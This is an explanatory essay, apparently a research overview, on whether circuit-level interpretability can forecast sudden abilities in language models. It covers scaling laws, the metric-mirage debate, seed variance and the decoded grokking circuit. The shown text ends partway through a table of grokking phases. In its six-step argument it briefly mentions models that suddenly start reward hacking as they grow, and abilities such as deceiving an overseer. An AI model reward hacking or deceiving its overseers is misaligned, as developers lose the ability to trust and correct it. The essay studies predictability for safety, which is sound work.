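# Using circuit-level understanding to make AI models more predictable and transparent

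## Background: how networks are trained, what a circuit is, and the argument in outline

Neural networks are computer programs that get their abilities from examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Their developers choose the training text, the size and layout of the network, and the procedure that adjusts it. The procedure then produces billions of numbers, and nobody chooses what each one means. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

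As a result, developers cannot list beforehand what a new model will be able to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, states that "new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably" and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. It lists both among the technical obstacles to managing AI.

The two problems may be connected. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its outputs by examining its parts and interfering with them. Some suspect that when an ability appears abruptly, it is because a circuit, a particular piece of the network's internal machinery, has just formed. If they are right, someone who watched the machinery could predict the ability before it appeared.

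### Weights, loss, checkpoints and seeds

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight, and training changes these weights. A language model works on text, which software first splits into tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

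The training loss measures how bad these guesses are. At each position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the overall loss is the average over all positions. For example, the loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A model trained this way may become good at arithmetic, French and computer security, although no step of the procedure is specific to any of them.

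Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints. Researchers can use them to find when an ability appeared, but only to within the interval between checkpoints. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reused a public collection of models with checkpoints every 5,000 training steps. At that spacing, an ability that grew steadily between steps 10,000 and 15,000 would seem to have appeared all at once.

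Training also involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the data come in a random order. A single number, the random seed, fixes both, so reusing the seed reproduces a run and changing it gives a different run of the same setup. Researchers repeat experiments with several seeds to tell a regular feature of training from an accident of one run. For instance, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained their small networks with five seeds and saw the same abrupt improvement each time.

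For a large language model, this is only the first stage, called pre-training, and it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model on smaller, selected sets of examples, or reward outputs that people or automatic checks approve of. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training. Most experiments on abilities that appear suddenly concern pre-training, or small networks trained in only one stage.

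### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token in its input. The list starts as a description of the token alone, and every layer adds something to it. Engineers call this running list the residual stream. If h stands for the list, one layer does the following:

new h = old h + (what the attention heads add) + (what the MLP adds)

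The additions come from attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, an older and simpler kind of network layer). Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. MLPs work on each position separately, transforming the information already there. According to Barez and colleagues, models often retrieve facts in their MLPs.

Suppose a model is given the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum stands in", where each word is one token. To continue it with "Rome", the model needs information about the Colosseum at the position of the last word, "in", and an attention head can copy it there. At "in", the head computes a query, a list of numbers that roughly describes what to look for. At each position up to and including "in", it computes a key, which roughly describes what that position contains. It then compares the query with each key to get a score. Suppose the score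 is 4 for "Colosseum" and 1 for each of the other three words. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, in this case about 0.87 for "Colosseum" and 0.04 for each of the others. The head copies information from the four positions in those proportions and adds it to the model's list of numbers at "in". Researchers say that the head at "in" attends to "Colosseum".

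A transformer could complete the sentence in three simple steps. An MLP in an early layer adds "located in Rome" to the list at "Colosseum". A head in a later layer attends from "in" to "Colosseum" and copies the location to the list at "in". The last step of the network turns that list into probabilities, with "Rome" the most likely. Researchers look for steps like these, though real models spread the work over more components.

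### Scaling laws

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know what they will get before they pay for it. For the loss, they can. Between 2020 and 2022 research groups led by Rosenfeld, Kaplan and Hoffmann worked out formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict the loss of a large model from the losses of small ones; *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the current practice back to them. The usual formula is

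L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model gets below, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer finds A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to cheap runs. If α comes out at one third, a network eight times as large halves the second term. There are no surprises in such a curve.

Individual abilities are harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. Only the last pattern, which they call breakthrough scaling, is a jump, so not all 28 tasks show sudden abilities. They also found that the pattern for the same task can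 differ between research teams. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one team's models but improved smoothly and predictably in another's, although both teams had trained on the same collection of text.

Breakthroughs are the hardest pattern to forecast, because small models' scores show no trend to extrapolate. If every small model scores 25% on a test with four answer choices, which is what guessing would give, extending the line through their scores predicts 25% for larger models too. Researchers have had more success relating abilities to a model's loss than to its size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss and ability correspond as long as the training data stay the same, even across different architectures.

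*Small-Scale Experiments* calls this perplexity-capability correspondence, where perplexity is another way to express the loss. From this correspondence alone, we can't predict at what loss an ability will appear if no model has reached that loss yet.

The average loss can fall smoothly even when a model acquires an ability suddenly. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens drops from 4 to 1 when the model acquires it. The average loss falls by 0.0003, which is too small to notice on a training curve.

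### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the Colosseum example, the circuit consists of the early MLP, the later attention head, and the connection that carries the location from the first to the second. Researchers draw circuits as diagrams, with the parts as nodes and the flow of information as arrows. A node can be a whole head or MLP, or something smaller. Single neurons often make poor nodes because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. Researchers therefore often work with directions in the network's activity, which are patterns across many neurons.

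A plausible circuit diagram still needs to be tested. The simplest test is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part of the network and seeing how the behaviour changes. If the model stops answering "Rome" when a researcher switches off the later head, it needed that head for the answer. It is just as important to check that the model's other behaviour remains intact, because damaging the whole network would also stop it answering "Rome". Nanda and colleagues used ablation to test their explanation of a small network that adds numbers on a clock face. They had identified a handful of periodic patterns, which they called key frequencies, as the ones the network computes with. Removing these reduced performance to the level of guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

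Ablation can mislead in two ways. Setting a part to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case the damage is poor evidence of what the part does. Researchers therefore often substitute the part's average value, or its value on some other input. Ablation can also make an important part look unnecessary, because other parts sometimes compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair.

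Activation patching is more selective. It copies internal values between runs of a model, or between models, to see whether the behaviour transfers too. In Bereska and Gavves's example, the researcher runs the model on a sentence about the Colosseum and stores its internal values, then runs it on a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris". In a third run, the researcher uses the Eiffel Tower sentence again but overwrites the output of one component with the value stored from the Colosseum run. If the answer changes to "Rome", that component carries information about the location.

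The result can be a matter of degree. Let M be the model's raw score for "Rome" minus its raw score for "Paris". The share of the behaviour that the patch recovers is

(M with the patch − M for the Eiffel Tower) / (M for the Colosseum − M for the Eiffel Tower)

If M is 3 for the Colosseum, −3 for the Eiffel Tower and 1.5 with the patch, the share is 4.5/6, or 75%. Copying Colosseum values into the Eiffel Tower run finds parts that are sufficient to produce the answer, while copying the other way finds parts that are necessary for it. When two components can each produce the answer alone, disabling one changes nothing, so only the search for sufficient parts will find them.

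A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour by describing the circuit that produces it, and is backed by interventions of this kind. Such explanations are rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### The argument in six steps

Nanda and colleagues set out the core of the argument in the introduction to their paper. They write that scale has brought risks as well as breakthroughs, and cite a 2022 finding by Pan and colleagues that a model with as little as 30% more weights can suddenly start reward hacking, which means that it scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Researchers "could better understand and predict these phase transitions", they argue, if they found progress measures, "metrics that precede and are causally linked to the phase transition"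 and that change more smoothly than it does. The falling loss cannot be used for this because it does not explain why the change happens. They propose getting the measures from mechanistic explanations, and they tried this on grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples perfectly and only much later gets unseen examples right.

One possible safety benefit of interpretability, according to Bereska and Gavves, is anticipating emergent capabilities before they fully appear. Barez and colleagues write that without this ability, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one if a small amount of extra training can bring a new capability.

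The argument has six steps, and a reader could accept some without accepting the others. For example, they might agree that circuits explain past jumps but doubt that anyone will predict the next one.

1. **Some abilities arrive in jumps.** A model's performance on a task changes a great deal over a small change in its size or in the length of its training, while the overall loss moves smoothly. The jump has to be in the model and not merely in the way someone scored it.

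2. **Circuits cause the jumps.** The ability appears because a circuit has formed. It is not enough that the two happen at about the same time. If researchers prevent the circuit from forming, the ability should fail to appear or appear later.

3. **The circuits form earlier, or more gradually, than the performance shows.** Without this step, looking inside a network would give no more notice than testing it from outside.

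4. **Researchers can recognise the formation in advance.** With a finished model, they can decode the circuit first and then look for traces of it in old checkpoints. A developer in the middle of a training run has no finished circuit to work from, and needs a signal that points to the coming ability and does not also go off in runs where the ability never arrives.

5. **All this holds for large models and dangerous abilities.** A network that adds numbers has one task and a few components. A frontier model has a vast number of both, and the abilities that worry people, such as breaking into computer networks or deceiving an overseer, are much harder to define than addition.

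6. **The warning and the understanding reduce risk.** The warning must come early enough for developers to do something with it, such as running further tests, changing the training data or stopping the run, and they must then actually do it. The understanding is supposed to help in its own right, by letting people check how a model reaches its outputs instead of judging it by the outputs alone.

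## What a performance jump is, and whether jumps are real

The argument depends first on performance jumps being real. Writers use terms such as "emergence" and "phase transition" for several kinds of jump, and evidence for one kind is not always evidence for another.

A jump across sizes is a difference between separately trained models. For example, a developer might train eight models of increasing size and find that the seventh can do something the sixth can't. This can happen even if nothing changed suddenly inside any of them. A jump during training is a steep rise in one network's score on a task between two checkpoints. Grokking is an unusual jump during training because it comes after the network has fitted its training examples perfectly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that large language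 models, by contrast, usually underfit their training text as a whole, though they may already have fitted particular patterns in it, such as addition.

Circuits form within one network over time, so they could most directly explain jumps that happen during training. A jump between model sizes supports the argument less directly because it is a difference between separate networks. The larger model may have room for a circuit that the smaller one lacks, or it may only form the same circuit earlier in training.

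### The reports of 2022

Jumps between model sizes drew attention first. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) contrasted the loss, which fell smoothly as models grew, with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-weight model got 8%, and the 175-billion-weight model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four answer options each. Those with fewer than 6 billion weights all scored below 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

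A few months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual definition. An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collected dozens of cases. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and 540 billion weights, which showed that more scale was enough.

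These comparisons are coarse, however. Most of the rise in GPT-3's addition scores occurs between two consecutive model sizes, and the larger model is 13 times the size of the smaller. That difference looks small only on a logarithmic axis.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had produced many of these jumps themselves, by the way they scored the answers. Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the model gets a point only if all ten are right. Suppose also that it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of a point is then p multiplied by itself ten times:

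| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The middle column improves steadily, while the last one starts near zero and then shoots up. Both describe the same four models.

If the loss per token follows a scaling law, falling with the number of weights N as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative, then the chance of getting one token right is p = exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting L tokens right is p^L. In the table, the loss in each row is a little under half the loss in the row above. Under a power law, halving the loss takes the same multiple of the model's size each time, so the rows are about evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis that researchers normally use for size. The jump in the last column would appear on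 such a graph even though the loss followed the power law exactly.

A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a success rate of 0.006 will score zero on a 100-question test more often than not, and a reader will conclude that it has no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens are not really independent, but the formula made predictions they could test. They gave GPT-3 models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also looked at the jumps that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under just two scoring rules. One is exact match, as in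 the table. The other gives a point on a multiple-choice question if the model puts more probability on the correct option than on any other, so a tiny shift in probability can change the score from zero to one. Finally, they took simple image networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size, counted only the images reproduced with an error below some cutoff, and got a jump.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they write that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities.

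All-or-nothing scoring suits some tasks, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong character may not run. For anyone worried about what a model can do, the change from 0.006 to 0.60 is real. The objection shows that a sudden change in the score does not imply a sudden change in the model. It also makes the change in the score less surprising, but only to someone who has been tracking p. Wei and colleagues had already seen the loss improve on six BIG-Bench tasks at model sizes where the ordinary scores stayed near chance, but they noted that they could not use this to predict the size at which the scores would rise sharply.

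### Scores without a threshold

To test whether jumps are real, Du and colleagues looked for them on measures that have no built-in threshold. They trained their own models on the same data and followed three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, through up to 3 trillion tokens of training. They tested checkpoints on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

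Du and colleagues repeated the measurement on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can change by any amount. It too stayed flat until a loss of about 2.2 and then rose. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had relied on this score because switching to it made the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappear. Du and colleagues found that it improved before the threshold, but they explain that it can do so without the model getting better at picking the correct answer. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that is often confidently wrong scores worse, and it can improve smoothly to 0.75 just by becoming less confident.

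This is good evidence that some abilities have an onset that the scoring did not create. The scores climbed gradually after that onset, so it isn't evidence of a leap. The value 2.2 depends on the training text and how the tokenizer splits it, so it does not carry over to other models. It is also unclear which ability began at that point. Some researchers attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. If so, the knowledge may have been building up for some time before the test could detect it.

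### How jumps can add up to a smooth curve

A single rare ability barely moves the average loss, but that alone does not explain why the loss falls along such a regular curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that it is smooth because it is the sum of a great many jumps. They assume that what a model learns comes in separate skills, which they call quanta, and that the model either has a skill or doesn't. Some skills are useful far more often than others. If we rank them from the most to the least used, the k-th is needed for a fraction of tokens

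p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

with α greater than zero. On a token that needs skill k, the loss is b before the model has learned the skill and a afterwards. Training picks up the most useful skills first, so a model with n skills has the first n on the list. Its average loss is therefore a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that need a skill further down. That share is the sum of all the p_k beyond n, which is roughly the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from n onwards, and this area is proportional to n^−α. So

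remaining loss ∝ n^−α

which is a power law, just as in the scaling laws. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the model, and the remaining loss falls with size in the same way. With the value of α that fits real language models, about 0.083, a model has to double its number of skills to reduce the remaining loss by 6%.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. The positions differed between subtasks, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for the more common subtasks. The average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law. This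 shows that the mechanism can work, but because the researchers built the problem out of separate skills, the result doesn't show whether language is also made of them.

For that, they compared the loss on individual tokens across different sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens draw on several skills at once, which would fit the theory, but a simpler explanation is that most learning is gradual. They then tried to identify the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights the smallest model would adjust to predict them better. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Beyond the largest hundred groups, group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. They put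 the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops on single tokens could be noise. Later work has kept the framework but relaxed its assumptions. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks probably learn many skills gradually and in parallel instead of one by one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how fast the loss falls with size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

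In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for hidden jumps within a single training run. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each digit of the answers every 20 steps. Grouping digits with similar loss curves separated them by place (units, tens and so on), but it did not pick out the digits that require carrying a one, and it showed no breakthroughs after step 1,000, where the average loss levels off.

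So they split up the loss a second time, using a method they call POLCA. A training step moves all the weights at once, but we can describe the movement as a sum of movements along separate directions, as we can describe a walk to the north-east as a walk north plus a walk east. For each digit, POLCA estimates how much of the change in loss came from each direction:

change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss along the direction × distance moved along it)

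with a correction for curvature. The directions are those in which the loss curves most sharply at various points in training. Now 35.5% of the groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, and in one group 97% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 51% in the best group from the plain loss curves. In a second small model, trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to points of grammar, such as when to expect "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

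A flat average can hide organised change. It is less clear that the change is sudden. The test for a breakthrough finds the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gently bending curve has one. The breakthroughs also appear in a part of the loss that POLCA has separated out, and the model's actual performance on carrying may improve smoothly while they happen.

### One size, many seeds

The studies of model size described so far are limited because they usually rely on one training run per model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much this matters. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, which a model can add only if it has learned a general method. For each model size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed.

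At many sizes, the results formed two separate peaks. Some networks had learned to add longer numbers and others had failed, with few in between. As the networks got larger, the share of successes and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size.

Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs succeed at five increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size, as in an ordinary scaling experiment, has a 57% chance of seeing failures up to some size and successes from then on, which would look just like a threshold. Another researcher with different seeds could find the threshold at a different size, or see the scores go up and down. In a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues could pick out one seed for which the ability appeared abruptly as size increased and another for which it improved almost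 in a straight line.

The two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the loss on the worst token of each answer, which varies continuously, so the scoring did not create them. The researchers disagree with both sides of the earlier dispute. They find that a network that can add long numbers really is different from one that can't, but that the size at which the ability appears in a single series of models is partly luck. They also found a real threshold at a smaller size. No network below it succeeded, but once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, highly successful ones suddenly appeared among the failures.

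A third experiment, on English grammar, shows that the groups differ in the rule they learned. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and a simpler one, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the simpler one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". With three layers, most of the 80 networks scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, because the larger networks applied one rule consistently and the seed determined which.

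Training a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues retrained parts of a small one. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion weights, to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 runs ended near 0% on MMLU and the others at 25% or more. Since guessing gives 25%, the difference was mostly in whether the model had relearned how to give a multiple-choice answer. Across runs, the loss on the test questions also had two peaks, while the general training loss had one. A model three times as large relearned the format every time. Because the runs started with most of their weights in common, the experiment doesn't show how much a large model's abilities would vary if its developer trained it again from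 scratch.

### The jumps that survive

Most of the famous cases from 2022 compare single runs of different sizes on tests with a threshold. Either feature can make a gradual change look like a jump, so these cases can't show that anything sudden happened inside a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, which seems right for jumps across model sizes. The onsets that Du and colleagues found are better supported, at least for the two exams they scored continuously, though an onset followed by a gradual climb is a weaker finding than a jump.

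Jumps during a single training run are easier to establish as real. The checkpoints all come from the same network, so a difference between seeds can't produce the jump, and if researchers measure it in loss, a threshold can't produce it either. The best-known case in language models meets both conditions. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training in 2022, measuring how much earlier text improved each model's predictions. In every model with more than one layer, the benefit rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, in the same units as the loss, at some point between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Grokking is also a jump within one run, and it happens in networks small enough for researchers to reverse-engineer completely.

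## Grokking: a jump explained by a fully decoded circuit

Researchers have worked out how some networks that grok compute their answers, and have traced how that computation developed during training. As a result, grokking has a more complete explanation than any other jump.

Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect at OpenAI while training small transformers to fill in tables (*Grokking*, 2022). Many of the tables came from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. A table for addition modulo 97 has a row and a column for each number from 0 to 96, and each cell holds the sum of its row and column modulo 97. The researchers trained the network on some of the cells and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that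 5 comes after 4.

In their best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It got nearly all the training cells right in under 1,000 steps, but it showed almost no sign of progress on the unseen cells until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Its loss on the unseen cells rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, then began to fall again. Anyone watching the usual curves during that rise would have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and would learn nothing more.

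The wait depends on how much of the table the network trains on. Power and colleagues tested this on a table for combining rearrangements of five objects. When training covered 25 to 30% of the cells, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50%. With a large enough share, the two accuracy curves rose together, without grokking. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data a network needed compared with most of the other techniques they tried. They also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a ring.

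### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the ring was for. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training, with weight decay set to 1. Each step was one epoch, a full pass through the training pairs. The network soon got every training pair right. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

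The network adds numbers by adding angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The embedding, which is the list of numbers that a token starts with, contains cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. These are the coordinates of points at the angles wa and wb.

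2. It combines the two points into the point at the angle w(a + b). The attention heads and the MLP do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A sum of 113 or more wraps around the circle, so the network needs no separate step to compute the remainder.

3. It compares this point with every possible answer c, using a third identity:

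   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c, the output weights can store them.

4. It does all this at several frequencies and adds up the results. The total is the raw score, or logit, of each answer.

The second step requires multiplication, which is awkward for a network that mostly computes weighted sums. Attention helps because a head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input.

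The arithmetic is easy to follow with a smaller modulus. Take 2 + 3 modulo 7, where the right answer is 5. At frequency 1, the angles are 2/7 and 3/7 of a turn, and the network's combined point is at 5/7 of a turn. The scores for each possible answer are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
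| 2 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **5** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer wins, but its lead over 4 and 6 is only 0.38, and the softmax would give it a probability of 31%. With all three frequencies, its lead is 3.5 and its probability is 85%, because the waves all peak at the right answer and cancel out everywhere else.

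A single frequency does much worse with a larger modulus. For 113, the right answer would lead the nearest wrong one by only 0.0015. But the network doesn't need all 56 available frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number needed for a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five. By McCracken and colleagues' formula, five frequencies picked at random for modulus 113 have at least an 87% chance of giving a lead of more than a tenth of the top score.

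### The evidence that it really does this

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence that the network uses this algorithm, since an algorithm can give the right answers without describing how the network computes them.

The first is that the network's weights and activations are periodic. A calculation called the Fourier transform can write any list of 113 numbers as a sum of waves of 56 different frequencies, and an arbitrary list would need most of them. The embedding needed only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of five, called the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

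They then examined how the network turns MLP activity into an answer. If the description is right, the output weights should respond to only ten patterns of activity, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Output weights rebuilt from ten such patterns differed from the real weights by less than 0.55%. The predicted cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in activity along each pattern. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and possible answers.

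The description also fit individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula using products of sines and cosines at one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in each neuron's activity.

The fourth line of evidence comes from intervening on the network. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the ten patterns in the MLP's activity halved the loss. Removing only those ten raised it from almost nothing to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability (4.73). This evidence is the most convincing of the four because it shows that the network depends on the parts identified in the explanation and can do without the rest. The fit is still approximate, since 79 neurons did not closely match a single-frequency formula.

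### Progress that the score does not show

A decoded network explains the ability but not why it appeared so late. One possibility is that training searches at random until it finds a solution, in which case there would be no warning signs to watch for. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on sparse parity, the odd-or-even problem that Michaud and colleagues later used for their 500 subtasks. Knowing only some of the relevant positions in the string doesn't help guess the answer, so the score stays at 50% for most of training and then rises sharply.

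Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and none succeeded early, whereas some would have by luck if training were a random search. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights and hardly at all on which examples it saw. They concluded that the network was improving all along in a way that the score didn't reflect. This suggested to them that progress measures must exist, which they define as quantities computed from the state of training that predict the time to success. One of theirs is the furthest that any weight has moved from its starting value. It grew during the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on random labels, where there was nothing to learn.

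They also analysed a simplified network in which the hidden growth can be calculated. Suppose there are 300 bits in three blocks of 100, with one relevant bit in each block. The network takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the three sums together. All the weights start at 1. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone and increases each relevant weight at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Since the three stay equal, each grows at a rate of w², which gives

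w(t) = 1/(1 − t)

if we measure time so that w would become infinite at t = 1. To get the parity right, the relevant bits have to outweigh the 99 irrelevant ones in their blocks. The accuracy is then roughly:

| Share of training time gone | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 75% | 4 | 52% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |

Three quarters of the way through, the weight has quadrupled but the accuracy has barely changed. Barak and colleagues proved that in this kind of network, when three or more bits are relevant, the share of training spent at near-chance accuracy approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

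### Three phases behind one jump

Nanda and colleagues adopted the idea of a progress measure but derived theirs from the decoded circuit. For each saved checkpoint, they measured how much of the network's performance came from the key frequencies.

Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything from its scores except a constant and the parts the algorithm predicts, which are cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do with the circuit alone, and it falls as the circuit improves.

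Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. It measures how well the network would do on those pairs without the circuit. Memorised answers are spread across all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore falls while the network memorises and rises when it starts to depend on the circuit instead.

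Together, the two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
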